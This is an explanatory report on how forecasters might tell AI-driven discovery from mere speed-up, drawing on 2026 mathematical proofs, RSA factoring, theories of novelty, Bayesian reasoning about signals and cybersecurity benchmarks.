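# Leading indicators that AI is shifting from speeding up routine work to making new discoveries

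## The difference between faster work and discovery

Artificial intelligence can help research by doing familiar work faster, or by finding things that familiar methods would not have reached. Two results from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the difference. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software, and with it split a 270-digit number called RSA-896 into its two prime factors. In October OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of computation and had been open since 2002. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code".

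The factoring of RSA-896 and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were both firsts, so being first cannot be what separates faster work from discovery. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, and anyone can multiply them to check the answer, but the way of factoring was not new. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor over thirty years). Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm. Another team with the same software and enough idle processors could have done the same. Moshkovitz knew of no comparable method for proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof used neither of the two codes she named as familiar, and she called its construction "alien craziness".

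In this report, speed-up means that AI does work known techniques could already do, but faster, more cheaply or in greater volume. Discovery means that AI produces a true, previously unknown result in a way that required more than applying an existing method.

The distinction between faster work and discovery applies to individual results, and a single AI system can produce both kinds. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes short programs and then develops better ones from the best of them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23 of them and equalled it on 36. The 23 improved answers were new, but they count as faster work by the account of Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four. He thought that an expert in the right area could have found any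 of them in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each.

Later that year another group asked AlphaEvolve for large values of a quantity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. The program it wrote turned out to be building high-dimensional cubes, a structure that, in Geordie Williamson's words, had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". No one had asked for cubes. (It was people who noticed them, by reading the code.)

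Faster work can itself lead to discovery. Williamson also said that an experiment which once took two weeks now takes 20 minutes, and that most of the time it doesn't work. If people can run thousands of experiments this quickly, some will turn up surprises even though most fail. This is one reason to expect faster work and discovery to arrive together. We can still distinguish them by asking whether a known technique led to the result, and the answer for the cubes is different from the answer for the 23 small improvements. The answer will often be a matter of degree, because a new instance of a known kind is less novel than a new method, and a new method is less novel than a new concept.

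### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists call a signal a leading indicator if it changes before the thing they want to predict. Builders apply for permits months before they hire, so permits lead construction jobs. Unemployment usually keeps rising after a recession ends, so it is a lagging indicator, useful mainly for confirming what has already happened. Forecasters also need a leading indicator to change early enough for them to act on it.

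Test results might be a leading indicator that AI can prove famous conjectures, while a published proof is a lagging one. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which few mathematicians had expected so soon. But olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so it was reasonable to doubt that solving them showed much about research ability. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof tested something closer to research. Mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Entrants had a week, and the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help.

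Even then, the signal was easy to underrate. On 13 April, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough". Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. An August article in Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that excited him in itself, not just as a leading indicator.

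In hindsight, the olympiad led by ten months and First Proof by three. But this evidence comes from one field and leaves out any other signals from 2025 that turned out to be false. A forecaster at the time could not have known which test to trust.

### What forecasters count

Much of the evidence comes from computer security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a software vulnerability as a flaw in a program's code or design that someone can exploit to compromise its security or function. For example, if a program sets aside room for a twenty-letter name and never checks the length, a longer name spills over into memory that the program uses for something else. Programmers have made this mistake in many products, and all the resulting flaws belong to one vulnerability class, the buffer overflow. According to CSET, most flaws that people find each year are variants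 of known patterns, and a wholly new class is uncommon. Faster routine work would therefore be enough to explain a rise in the number of flaws AI finds, but it would be much harder to explain the discovery of a new class that way.

In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws), the security company Securin asks whether AI is speeding up a familiar process or finding different kinds of flaws. It concludes from its data that AI is doing more than adding speed and volume. Securin sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Even if the mix of flaws is different, they could all belong to known classes.

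Hacking contests give a clearer score. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers plant a flaw in each task and hide a string of characters behind it. For example, a mock web shop might have a badly written login page, with the string in the administrator's account. Handing in the string proves that an entrant got in. But the organisers already understood the flaw, so a win shows skill with known kinds of flaw, unless the entrant found a way in that the organisers never intended.

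A CTF or the olympiad's six problems can serve as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Benchmarks saturate when scores get so close to the maximum that the test stops separating good systems from better ones. The models of July 2025 solved five of the six olympiad problems, which is close to saturation, so even a vastly stronger model could have beaten them by only one.

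Open problems have no such ceiling. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered, such as P versus NP, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check the solutions to a problem can always find them quickly too. The Unique Games Conjecture was another. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), it states roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem unless somebody published it long ago and everybody forgot. AI models are good at finding such forgotten answers.

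The best available way to confirm that a long, machine-written proof is right is to write it in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can verify every step. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) is an extreme example. Its proof runs to about 35,000 lines, but a reader has to check only the 13 that state the theorem, to make sure they match the claim in the title.

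Without such a check, ordinary errors get through. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, including the Unique Games proof. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error and patched 14 more, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI had cautioned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a note quoted in the index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

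A machine check can show that a proof is correct, but not whether its ideas are new. The Unique Games proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the batch. Moshkovitz based her verdict on a first reading, done overnight, of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. She knows the field's standard constructions well, so her judgement that this is not one of them deserves a good deal of weight. Nobody could have known that week how widely the new idea would apply.

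### Why forecasters care

Speed-up tends to follow trends in cost and volume, and a forecaster can extend a trend. Take factoring again, since the secrecy of RSA encryption depends on how hard it is. The number field sieve, the standard method for large numbers on ordinary computers, needs very roughly

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number N. Going from 896 bits to 2,048, a common size for keys in use, multiplies the work by about 35 billion, which is 35 doublings. If the price of computing halved every two years, cheaper computing alone would take some seventy years to close the gap. The estimate is crude, but it fits the judgement of Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, that keys of that size remain out of reach for classical computers.

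Suppose someone finds an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. The seventy years applied only to the old method, so that figure would no longer hold. As Newsroom America points out, such an algorithm could in theory break RSA without a quantum computer.

Something like this happened in October to a purely theoretical quantity, the time in which a computer is guaranteed to factor a number N without using randomness. Mathematicians had taken more than forty years to lower the best proven bound from about N^(1/4) to N^(1/5). Then AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any solution to certain logic puzzles must be. In less than 24 hours, Rousseau used part of the same method to prove that the exponent can be any positive number, however small. Nobody extending the old trend would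 have forecast this. The result does not weaken RSA, because the factoring methods people use in practice already beat these bounds.

Defences have the same weakness as forecasts, because security teams build their scanners and coding rules around the classes of flaw they know about. CSET notes that even an AI-driven fuzzer, which feeds a program odd inputs until it breaks, can find only specific types of flaw. If attackers only find known flaws faster, defenders can respond by patching faster, but if attackers find a new class of flaw, defenders may not yet have a defence to speed up.

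Speed-up can be uneven, as when the factoring record fell twice in 16 days. Faster work can also do harm. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that automated exploitation gives unsophisticated attackers capabilities far beyond their understanding. In any given year, that could easily do more damage than one brilliant new attack. The distinction between speed-up and discovery helps a forecaster decide which forecasting method to trust, but it is a poor measure of how much to worry.

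Several kinds of institution rely on the distinction between faster work and discovery, though they seldom put it in those words. AI companies publish safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "High" level for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that open up qualitatively new ones. Security agencies have to decide how soon everyone should replace ageing encryption, and a steady decline in the computing needed to break it allows a timetable that a new algorithm would not. Research funders need to know what has become scarce. Huxiu reports that the mathematicians who advise on OpenAI's releases have called for money to verify AI results, which makes sense if machines are producing new ideas faster than people can absorb them.

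### Where AI stood in December 2026

By then AI had clearly made new discoveries. The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was settled in July, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. In September, OpenAI's proof about the behaviour of fluids settled one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The batch with the Unique Games proof followed on 6 October, with 372 results in all by Aaronson's count. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company added the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and new results in physics later that month. In November, Claude produced a proof that separates VP from VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, though P versus NP itself was still open. The same month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, in partnership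 with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

There is still dispute about how often this happens, how novel the results are, which fields they come from, and how much humans help. There is little public evidence on frequency. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems at once, its researcher Noam Brown added that "we did try other major problems without success" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), but he did not say how many. The range of fields is also narrow, since nearly everything in the list above is mathematics or theoretical computer science, where a computer can check the answer.

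How much a human helped is the hardest of these to judge from outside. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out to prove that a popular optimisation method from 1983 always converges. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu discarded the errors and gave the useful steps back to ChatGPT, and after about twelve hours over three days he had proved a simplified case. The full proof took a few more days. The question had been open for 42 years, so the result was certainly new, but Ryu himself said that ChatGPT had "really accelerated the discovery".

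## How a signal could tell discovery from speed-up

A signal of discovery has to indicate novelty, and scholars have meant different things by novelty. Philosophers and psychologists ask how someone arrives at a new idea. Economists ask where the supply of ideas comes from. Scientometricians, who study science by counting and comparing papers, try to measure how new each paper is.

### What makes an idea new

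*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas for the first time, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking and finds things that its rules allow but nobody has yet produced. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. The old rule was that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, and his proposal opened up a branch of chemistry that this rule had excluded.

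Boden also separates ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a 1980s program that searched tables of measurements for constant ratios and products and rediscovered well-known scientific laws. The laws were new only to BACON. A rediscovery adds nothing to science, but it can be good evidence of what a system can do, provided the system had no access to the original discovery. That lack of access is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the world's literature.

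The boundary between exploring and transforming is less firm than the benzene example suggests. Alan Bundy gives the example of rugby in a comment under the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay on Boden's theory. Players explore what the rules allow, and the sport's governing board occasionally changes the rules, but the board is itself exploring a larger space of possible rules. Boden answers this kind of objection by saying that transforming alters some of the starting rules and exploring does not, though she accepts that someone still has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. This works as a definition, but it is less useful to an outside observer, who sees only the result and has no list of the rules a language model started from.

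Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers, because they could pair ideas endlessly but lacked the knowledge of the world to pick out the interesting pairs. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gave 35 of them pairs of unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and asked for links. The models were 10 to 16 percentage points better at finding associations and analogies than at blending the two things into one.

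Economists often treat all new ideas as combinations of existing ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing old ones. Each success joins the stock and can be crossed again. A stock of 100 ideas makes 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in a hundred is useful, the stock rises to about 150 ideas, which make 11,175 pairs. Before long there are more pairs than anyone could examine, so Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than our ability to come up with them.

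The mathematician Terence Tao makes a similar point in Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview recorded before the proofs of autumn 2026. Tao says that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, and that the bottleneck is now checking them and working out which ones matter.

If every idea is a combination, though, we can't use that fact to judge which ideas are more novel. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) describes the usual division, between wholly new elements and new combinations of old ones, as a "foundational dichotomy". Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013) studied the combinations in 17.9 million papers by checking which journals each paper cited together and how often that pairing would occur by chance. The highest-impact papers mostly contained very conventional combinations, with a few unusual ones, and such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited.

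*Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023) looked for new elements as well as new combinations, searching 75 million titles and abstracts for words, phrases and word pairs that had never appeared before. About 7% of papers introduced a new word, 25% a new phrase and 61% a new pair of words. Because most papers contain a new combination, finding one in an AI's output is weak evidence of discovery.

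Scores of this kind are also poor at recognising great discoveries. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (Xiang, Welke and colleagues, 2026) matched 172 papers behind Nobel Prizes with ordinary papers from the same journal, year and field. The standard scores for unusual combinations told the two groups apart about as well as chance. In a further test on 142 pairs, a count of new phrase combinations did best, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That may be good enough for studying trends across thousands of papers, but it is too inaccurate for deciding whether a particular AI result is a discovery.

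### Does built-in theory limit machine learning?

Some philosophers doubt that machine learning can produce anything very novel, because people build their existing theories into it. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion calls arguments of this kind "presupposition arguments" and answers two of them.

Emanuele Ratti ranks novelty in molecular biology at three levels, from lowest to highest: adding a model to an existing family of models, revising the family, and changing the concepts that biologists use to describe what they study. He argues that machine learning only ever reaches the lowest level. Biologists either train a system on examples they have labelled with existing concepts, or let it sort unlabelled data and use the same concepts to interpret the groups it finds. When an output conflicts with theory, they rely on the theory to decide whether to believe the output.

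Florian Boge worries more about understanding, because a deep neural network can predict well even when nobody can say what its parts stand for. It might therefore detect something new that nobody can explain, and Boge thinks a conceptual shift would follow only if the "right set of geniuses" happened to be around. Boge also suggests that a prediction is stronger when nobody used information about the predicted phenomenon to design or train the model, which philosophers call use novelty.

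Champion replies that labelling a thing is not the same as understanding it. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Their labels recorded only whether an aftershock had struck a given place, and why aftershocks strike where they do remained an open question. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, the network scored 0.849 and the existing theory 0.583, so the theory was clearly missing something. Researchers then studied the network's predictions and identified three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all of their pattern.

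Champion also objects that changing concepts is only one way to make a difference to science. Mario Krenn and colleagues used a search program to design experiments in quantum optics. They let it use two crystals, each thought to produce pairs of photons entangled in three dimensions, so they expected nine dimensions at most. The program found a design with ten. The physicists traced the extra dimension to an event in which the two crystals fire together. Other branches of optics already used this trick, but nobody had applied it to this problem. Krenn's team later generalised it into what they regard as a new concept.

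Champion seems to me too quick a winner only on one point, and it is Ratti's last one.

Researchers use accepted theory to decide which surprising outputs deserve their time, so they may dismiss a result that is true but strange. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean accepts a valid proof however odd it looks. Champion also judges people and machines as a single team. That is reasonable for asking whether science advanced, but it doesn't show how much of the advance came from the machine.

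A broader objection is that there is no real line to draw, because human researchers also recombine old ideas. Tao says that mathematicians approach a new problem by trying the standard techniques one by one. Even in papers in top journals, existing methods typically solve about 80% of the problem, and the authors invent something for the rest. Hardly anyone now solves a problem without relying on earlier work. This is true outside mathematics too. *Recipes and Economic Growth* describes Gutenberg's printing press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press.

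The objection does defeat the common argument that an AI system made no discovery because it "only recombined what it had read." Anyone who accepts that argument must also deny that Gutenberg made a discovery. But a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Factoring RSA-896 would be a clear case of speed-up, and proving the Unique Games Conjecture would be a clear case of discovery. The objection therefore supports a scale instead of a yes-or-no test.

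### Four grades of novelty

The scale below has four grades. It borrows from all three traditions, and its examples owe nothing to AI.

| Grade | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known kind | One more item that existing concepts already cover | The virus SARS-CoV-2, a new member of a known family |
| New combination of known methods | A way of using familiar methods together | Gutenberg's printing press |
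| New method | A procedure that others can apply to further problems | The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA by repeated doubling |
| New concept or question | Something researchers could not previously define or ask | The bit, as a unit of information |

The scale sometimes disagrees with the scientometric measures when a paper introduces a new name but not a new concept. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) gives SARS-CoV-2 as an example of a wholly new element, and a program that counts new words would rate the first paper on it highly. But virologists already knew about coronaviruses and how to identify another.

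A new instance found with a standard technique is speed-up, and a new method or concept is discovery. A new combination can be either, depending on how hard it was to see that the methods would fit together. These grades can be hard to tell apart. PCR, for example, could be called a combination, because biologists already had the enzyme, the short strands of DNA that start the copying, and the means of heating and cooling a test tube. It counts as a new method because other laboratories could use the procedure on their own problems.

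That kind of evidence takes time. Tao says that whether an idea like the bit proves fruitful depends on what other people later do with it, so nobody can grade it in isolation on the day it appears. Early citations do not help much. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, warn that funders who rely on early citation counts may be biased against novel research. This is a problem for forecasters because higher-grade results take longer to confirm.

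There is also less evidence at the top of the scale. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* distinguishes AI systems that pursue a goal people have set, such as predicting the shape of a protein, from newer ones meant to suggest what researchers should study. Most successes so far have come from the first kind. In the summer of 2026, King still considered it an unsolved problem for AI to invent concepts its designers had not specified. The Unique Games proof came a few weeks later and appears to contain a new method, but it is too early to know whether it also contains a new concept.

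### How far a signal should move belief

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI in some field has begun to make discoveries, and an 80% chance that it is only speeding up known work. Then a signal arrives. How much should it change the forecaster's mind? That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal if discovery is under way, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is only speed-up. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

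new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A belief of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The figures in the next table are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

| Signal | Probability if discovery | Probability if only speed-up | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record score on a familiar test | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| A result that specialists judge to be a new method | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
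| The same judgement, when specialists often miss precedents | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 33% |

The record score is very likely if AI is making discoveries, but almost as likely if it isn't, so seeing it raises belief in discovery by only two percentage points. The apparent new method is a much better signal because it would be very surprising if AI were not making discoveries. Even if AI is making them, though, the method has only a 30% chance of appearing.

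The last row shows how easily a good signal goes bad. Suppose some results that look like new methods are rediscoveries, and specialists fail to notice. Such mistakes can happen whether or not AI is making discoveries, but they matter most when it is not, because then every apparent new method is a mistake of some kind. If they raise the probability under speed-up from 0.03 to 0.15, the same announcement takes belief to 33% instead of 71%. (For simplicity, the table leaves the probability under discovery at 0.3.)

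The absence of a signal is also evidence. If no new method appears in the period when the forecaster expected one, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 to 0.97, and the forecaster's belief that discovery has begun falls from 20% to 15%. If no record score appears, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.2, and belief falls from 20% to 11%. The absence of a record score is therefore stronger evidence against discovery than its presence would be for it.

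Weak signals can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent signals as weak as the record score would raise belief from 20% to 45%. Ten records by the same model on similar tests would raise it much less, since a single improvement in the model could explain them all.

### Checks that protect a signal

The main concern is the probability in the speed-up column, which is the chance of seeing the signal when AI is only speeding up routine work. Each check below keeps that probability low by ruling out an ordinary way routine work can look like discovery.

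Searching the earlier literature helps guard against rediscovery, but it is difficult because an old paper may contain the same idea in different words or in another field. Zhao and Zhang point out that no database covers every discipline and period, so a novelty score nearly always measures novelty only against the literature searched. Software can help, but Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, whose system runs its own novelty searches, list automated novelty assessment among the system's difficulties in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026). A claim that has survived a year of attention from specialists deserves more trust than a new one, but waiting a year uses up the warning time that made the signal valuable.

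Another approach is to train a model only on work from before a certain date and see whether it makes a later discovery. If a model trained only on chemistry from before Kekulé's proposal suggested a ring for benzene, that historical rediscovery would be excellent evidence of ability. Researchers have tried less ambitious versions. Khosrowi describes a competition called Science4Cast, in which programs were given the connections between concepts in AI research up to some date and had to predict which pairs later papers would connect. Success shows that a program can anticipate which directions researchers will take, but not necessarily that it can find ones they would not have taken.

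Unpublished results offer a similar test. A team at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist about a mechanism by which genes move between bacteria. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer the team had already found by experiment but had not published. This is a better test than one with a published answer, but a group's earlier papers and the wording of its question may still contain hints, so a careful test would check both.

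Passing a test on later data does not prove that an idea is right, either. Tao gives the example of Johann Bode, who fitted a simple numerical pattern to the distances of the six known planets from the sun. Uranus, discovered later, fitted the pattern, and so did Ceres, which filled a gap in it. But Neptune was far from where the pattern predicted, which showed that the earlier matches had been a coincidence based on very little data.

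Organisers can also choose the problems in advance, as First Proof did with its ten research questions. Otherwise a company can try many problems and decide afterwards which were important. It also helps to set the standard of success beforehand, including how much human help is allowed and who will judge whether a method is new.

A record of human input shows how much of a result to credit to the machine. One of Champion's cases sets a high standard. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict which defendants judges would detain before trial, partly from their mug shots. To find out which facial features the model was using, they altered synthetic faces to change its prediction and asked people to describe the difference. The answers included "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". The researchers chose people without expertise so that nobody's knowledge of the courts would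 add to the model's findings. They also checked that the model's predictions explained more of the judges' decisions than all previously known facial traits combined.

Few announcements of AI results come with anything like that. King asks for complete provenance, a full record of where each part of a result came from. For a mathematical proof, it would show who chose the problem, what hints the model received, how many answers people threw away and who first saw that one was worth keeping. Without that record, outsiders wouldn't know that Ryu spent twelve hours sorting useful steps from errors, and the proof would look like ChatGPT's work.

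Finally, one can give the same problem to a weaker or older system. If last year's model also solves it with the same tools and number of attempts, the result is not a sign of a new ability. More likely, nobody had tried the problem on the older model. The conditions must match because a new model with a thousand attempts will often beat an old one with ten. The older system must also have no access to the new solution, which may be widely available online within hours. If the older system fails a fair test, that is evidence of a change in ability, though the change might still be greater skill with known methods.

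### Selection bias and the missing denominator

Tao's main warning is about unannounced attempts, which none of these checks cover. He estimates that when people run AI systematically over large collections of open problems, such as those Paul Erdős left, the success rate on any one problem is perhaps 1% or 2%. But the systems can attempt hundreds of problems, and the public hears about the ones they solve. Tao expected the same to happen with famous problems. An AI would solve one by luck, using an approach that everyone had missed, and mathematicians who then tried the AI on their own favourite problem would find the usual success rate of 1% or 2%.

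The success rate may well have risen since Tao gave the interview. The argument does not depend on the exact rate, because a list of successes looks impressive at almost any rate if the number of attempts is large and secret. Noam Brown did not give that number when he mentioned OpenAI's failed attempts.

The likelihood ratio shows how much secrecy weakens the evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system capable only of speed-up has a 1% chance per problem of producing something that specialists mistake for a new method, while a system capable of discovery has a 5% chance of producing an apparent new method. On a single problem chosen in advance, an apparent new method then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability that the system is capable of discovery from 20% to 56%.

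Now let a company try 300 problems and announce only that it has found a new method. The speed-up system would have a 95% chance of at least one such success, and the discovering system would be almost certain of one. The ratio is barely above 1, so belief rises from 20% to 21%. If the company instead reports 15 successes in 300 attempts, the evidence for discovery is overwhelming, because the speed-up system would produce about three. (This assumes that the two rates are known and that the attempts are independent, which is generous.)

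Tao proposes a standard set of challenge problems, so that the public does not have to rely on companies that publish their successes but not their failures. It would also help if companies registered their attempts before starting, as medical researchers register clinical trials.

Human researchers do not report how many attempts they made either. Kepler spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits to cubes and other regular solids before he found that they were ellipses, and Tao suspects there were further failures that Kepler never published. The ellipses were still a discovery, and so is a proof that contains a new method, however many attempts failed first. The number of attempts does matter for estimating how often the system makes discoveries and how likely an apparent new method is to be a mistake.

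### Cheap search in great volume

Even a complete record can leave it unclear whether a result counts as discovery or speed-up. Thomas Edison's team found a filament for the light bulb by testing one material after another, which a reader of the National Humanities Center essay calls brute-force creativity. The search took patience and a way to tell when a filament worked, but no new theory of filaments.

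AI makes this kind of patient search much easier. For example, a field with 100 known techniques and 1,000 open problems has 4,950 pairs of techniques, and so nearly five million ways to try a pair on a problem. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the field contains about 500 solutions that need no new technique. A mathematician who made ten serious attempts a year would need about half a million years to try every combination. A machine might do it in a month, provided it could check its own answers.

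Nobody knows how many such solutions real fields contain. Patel asked Tao what would happen if someone applied every known technique to every open problem, and Tao replied that the data to answer this do not yet exist. At least one well-known precedent exists outside mathematics. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The parts of the hypothesis were already in the literature, but no one had read them all. Some papers connected fish oil with blood thickness, and others connected blood thickness with the syndrome, but none connected fish oil with the syndrome.

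The 500 solutions are hard to classify as speed-up or discovery. The techniques were all available, which suggests speed-up, but nobody knew which two would work, and no human team could have found out by the same search. Krenn's ten-dimensional design is even harder to classify, because an automated search found an old trick in a new setting and people then drew a general concept from it. Cases like these belong under new combinations, and an honest report of one gives the size of the search along with the result.

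The number of attempts a system needs is also informative. A system that needs five million attempts is relying on volume. If a later system finds equally difficult combinations in fifty, it is much better at judging which ideas are worth trying, the part of creativity Boden thought computers lacked. A fall in attempts per success, on problems of the same difficulty, could therefore give early warning of a change that the list of successes would not show, but outsiders can see it only if companies publish their failures.

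## Hacking competitions, mathematics exams and simulated networks

Companies rarely publish how often their AI systems fail. Tests record failures because the organisers choose the questions in advance and mark every answer. But somebody already knows the answers to most tests, which limits their value as evidence of discovery.

### Tests with known answers

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a well-known computer security benchmark, uses 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag contests held between 2022 and 2024. An AI agent gets a description and some files, types a command on a Linux machine, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A program scores the answer one if it matches the hidden string and zero if it doesn't. Each task comes with a script that solves it, included to prove that the task can be solved,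 so all 40 already had a known solution.

Cybench measures the difficulty of its hacking tasks by how long the first human team took to solve each one in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 these times predicted very well which tasks AI models could solve. Most of the models' attempts succeeded on tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less, but without hints none succeeded on longer tasks. The best score on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, and the leading models reached the ceiling early in 2026.

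People often post solutions to old contest tasks online, and a model may have been trained on them. Live contests avoid this problem because their tasks are new. In March 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, arranged for AI teams to enter two of them. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in AI vs. Humans, and in the top 10% of about 8,000 in Cyber Apocalypse. However, a team's placing depends on speed as well as skill.

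The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also runs capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking tests. In April 2026, according to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the hardest set, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one reverse-engineering task, which involved working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, which would make GPT-5.5 roughly 70 times faster and the task a clear case of speed-up.

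Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a similar test in mathematics called FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, and the models available then could solve less than 70%. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems won gold in July 2025 without solving the hardest of the six problems, and in July 2026 they achieved perfect scores.

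### How tests fill up

Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve. A typical test has a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, so a system that improves steadily will gain slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple model of this is

share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

where a is the system's ability compared with the average difficulty of the questions. As a goes from −3 to 3 in equal steps, the score goes through 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The steps in the middle add 23 points each and the steps at the ends add 7, although the improvement is the same every time.

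On this model, the rise from 35% to 82% on Cybench was a gain in ability of about 2.1 units. A second gain of that size would have added only about 15 points. Scores can therefore leap in the middle of a test's range without AI having acquired a new kind of ability, and level off near the top while AI is still improving.

AI models also saturate tests sooner than they used to. Cybench lasted about a year and a half. AISI's simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, have lasted less time. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, the 32-step range The Last Ones, in April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote,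 "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Part of the explanation is that progress has been faster than expected. AISI estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. If the hardest task on a new test is 16 times as long as the longest one AI can complete, AI needs four doublings to reach it, so the test should last 32 months at the old rate and about 19 at the new one.

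Test questions that AI cannot already answer are also getting harder to write. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI advised designers of reasoning tests to give up at least one of four things: using only text, keeping tasks short, making answers easy to grade, and relying on experts to outperform AI. Designers who insist on all four will struggle to find such questions.

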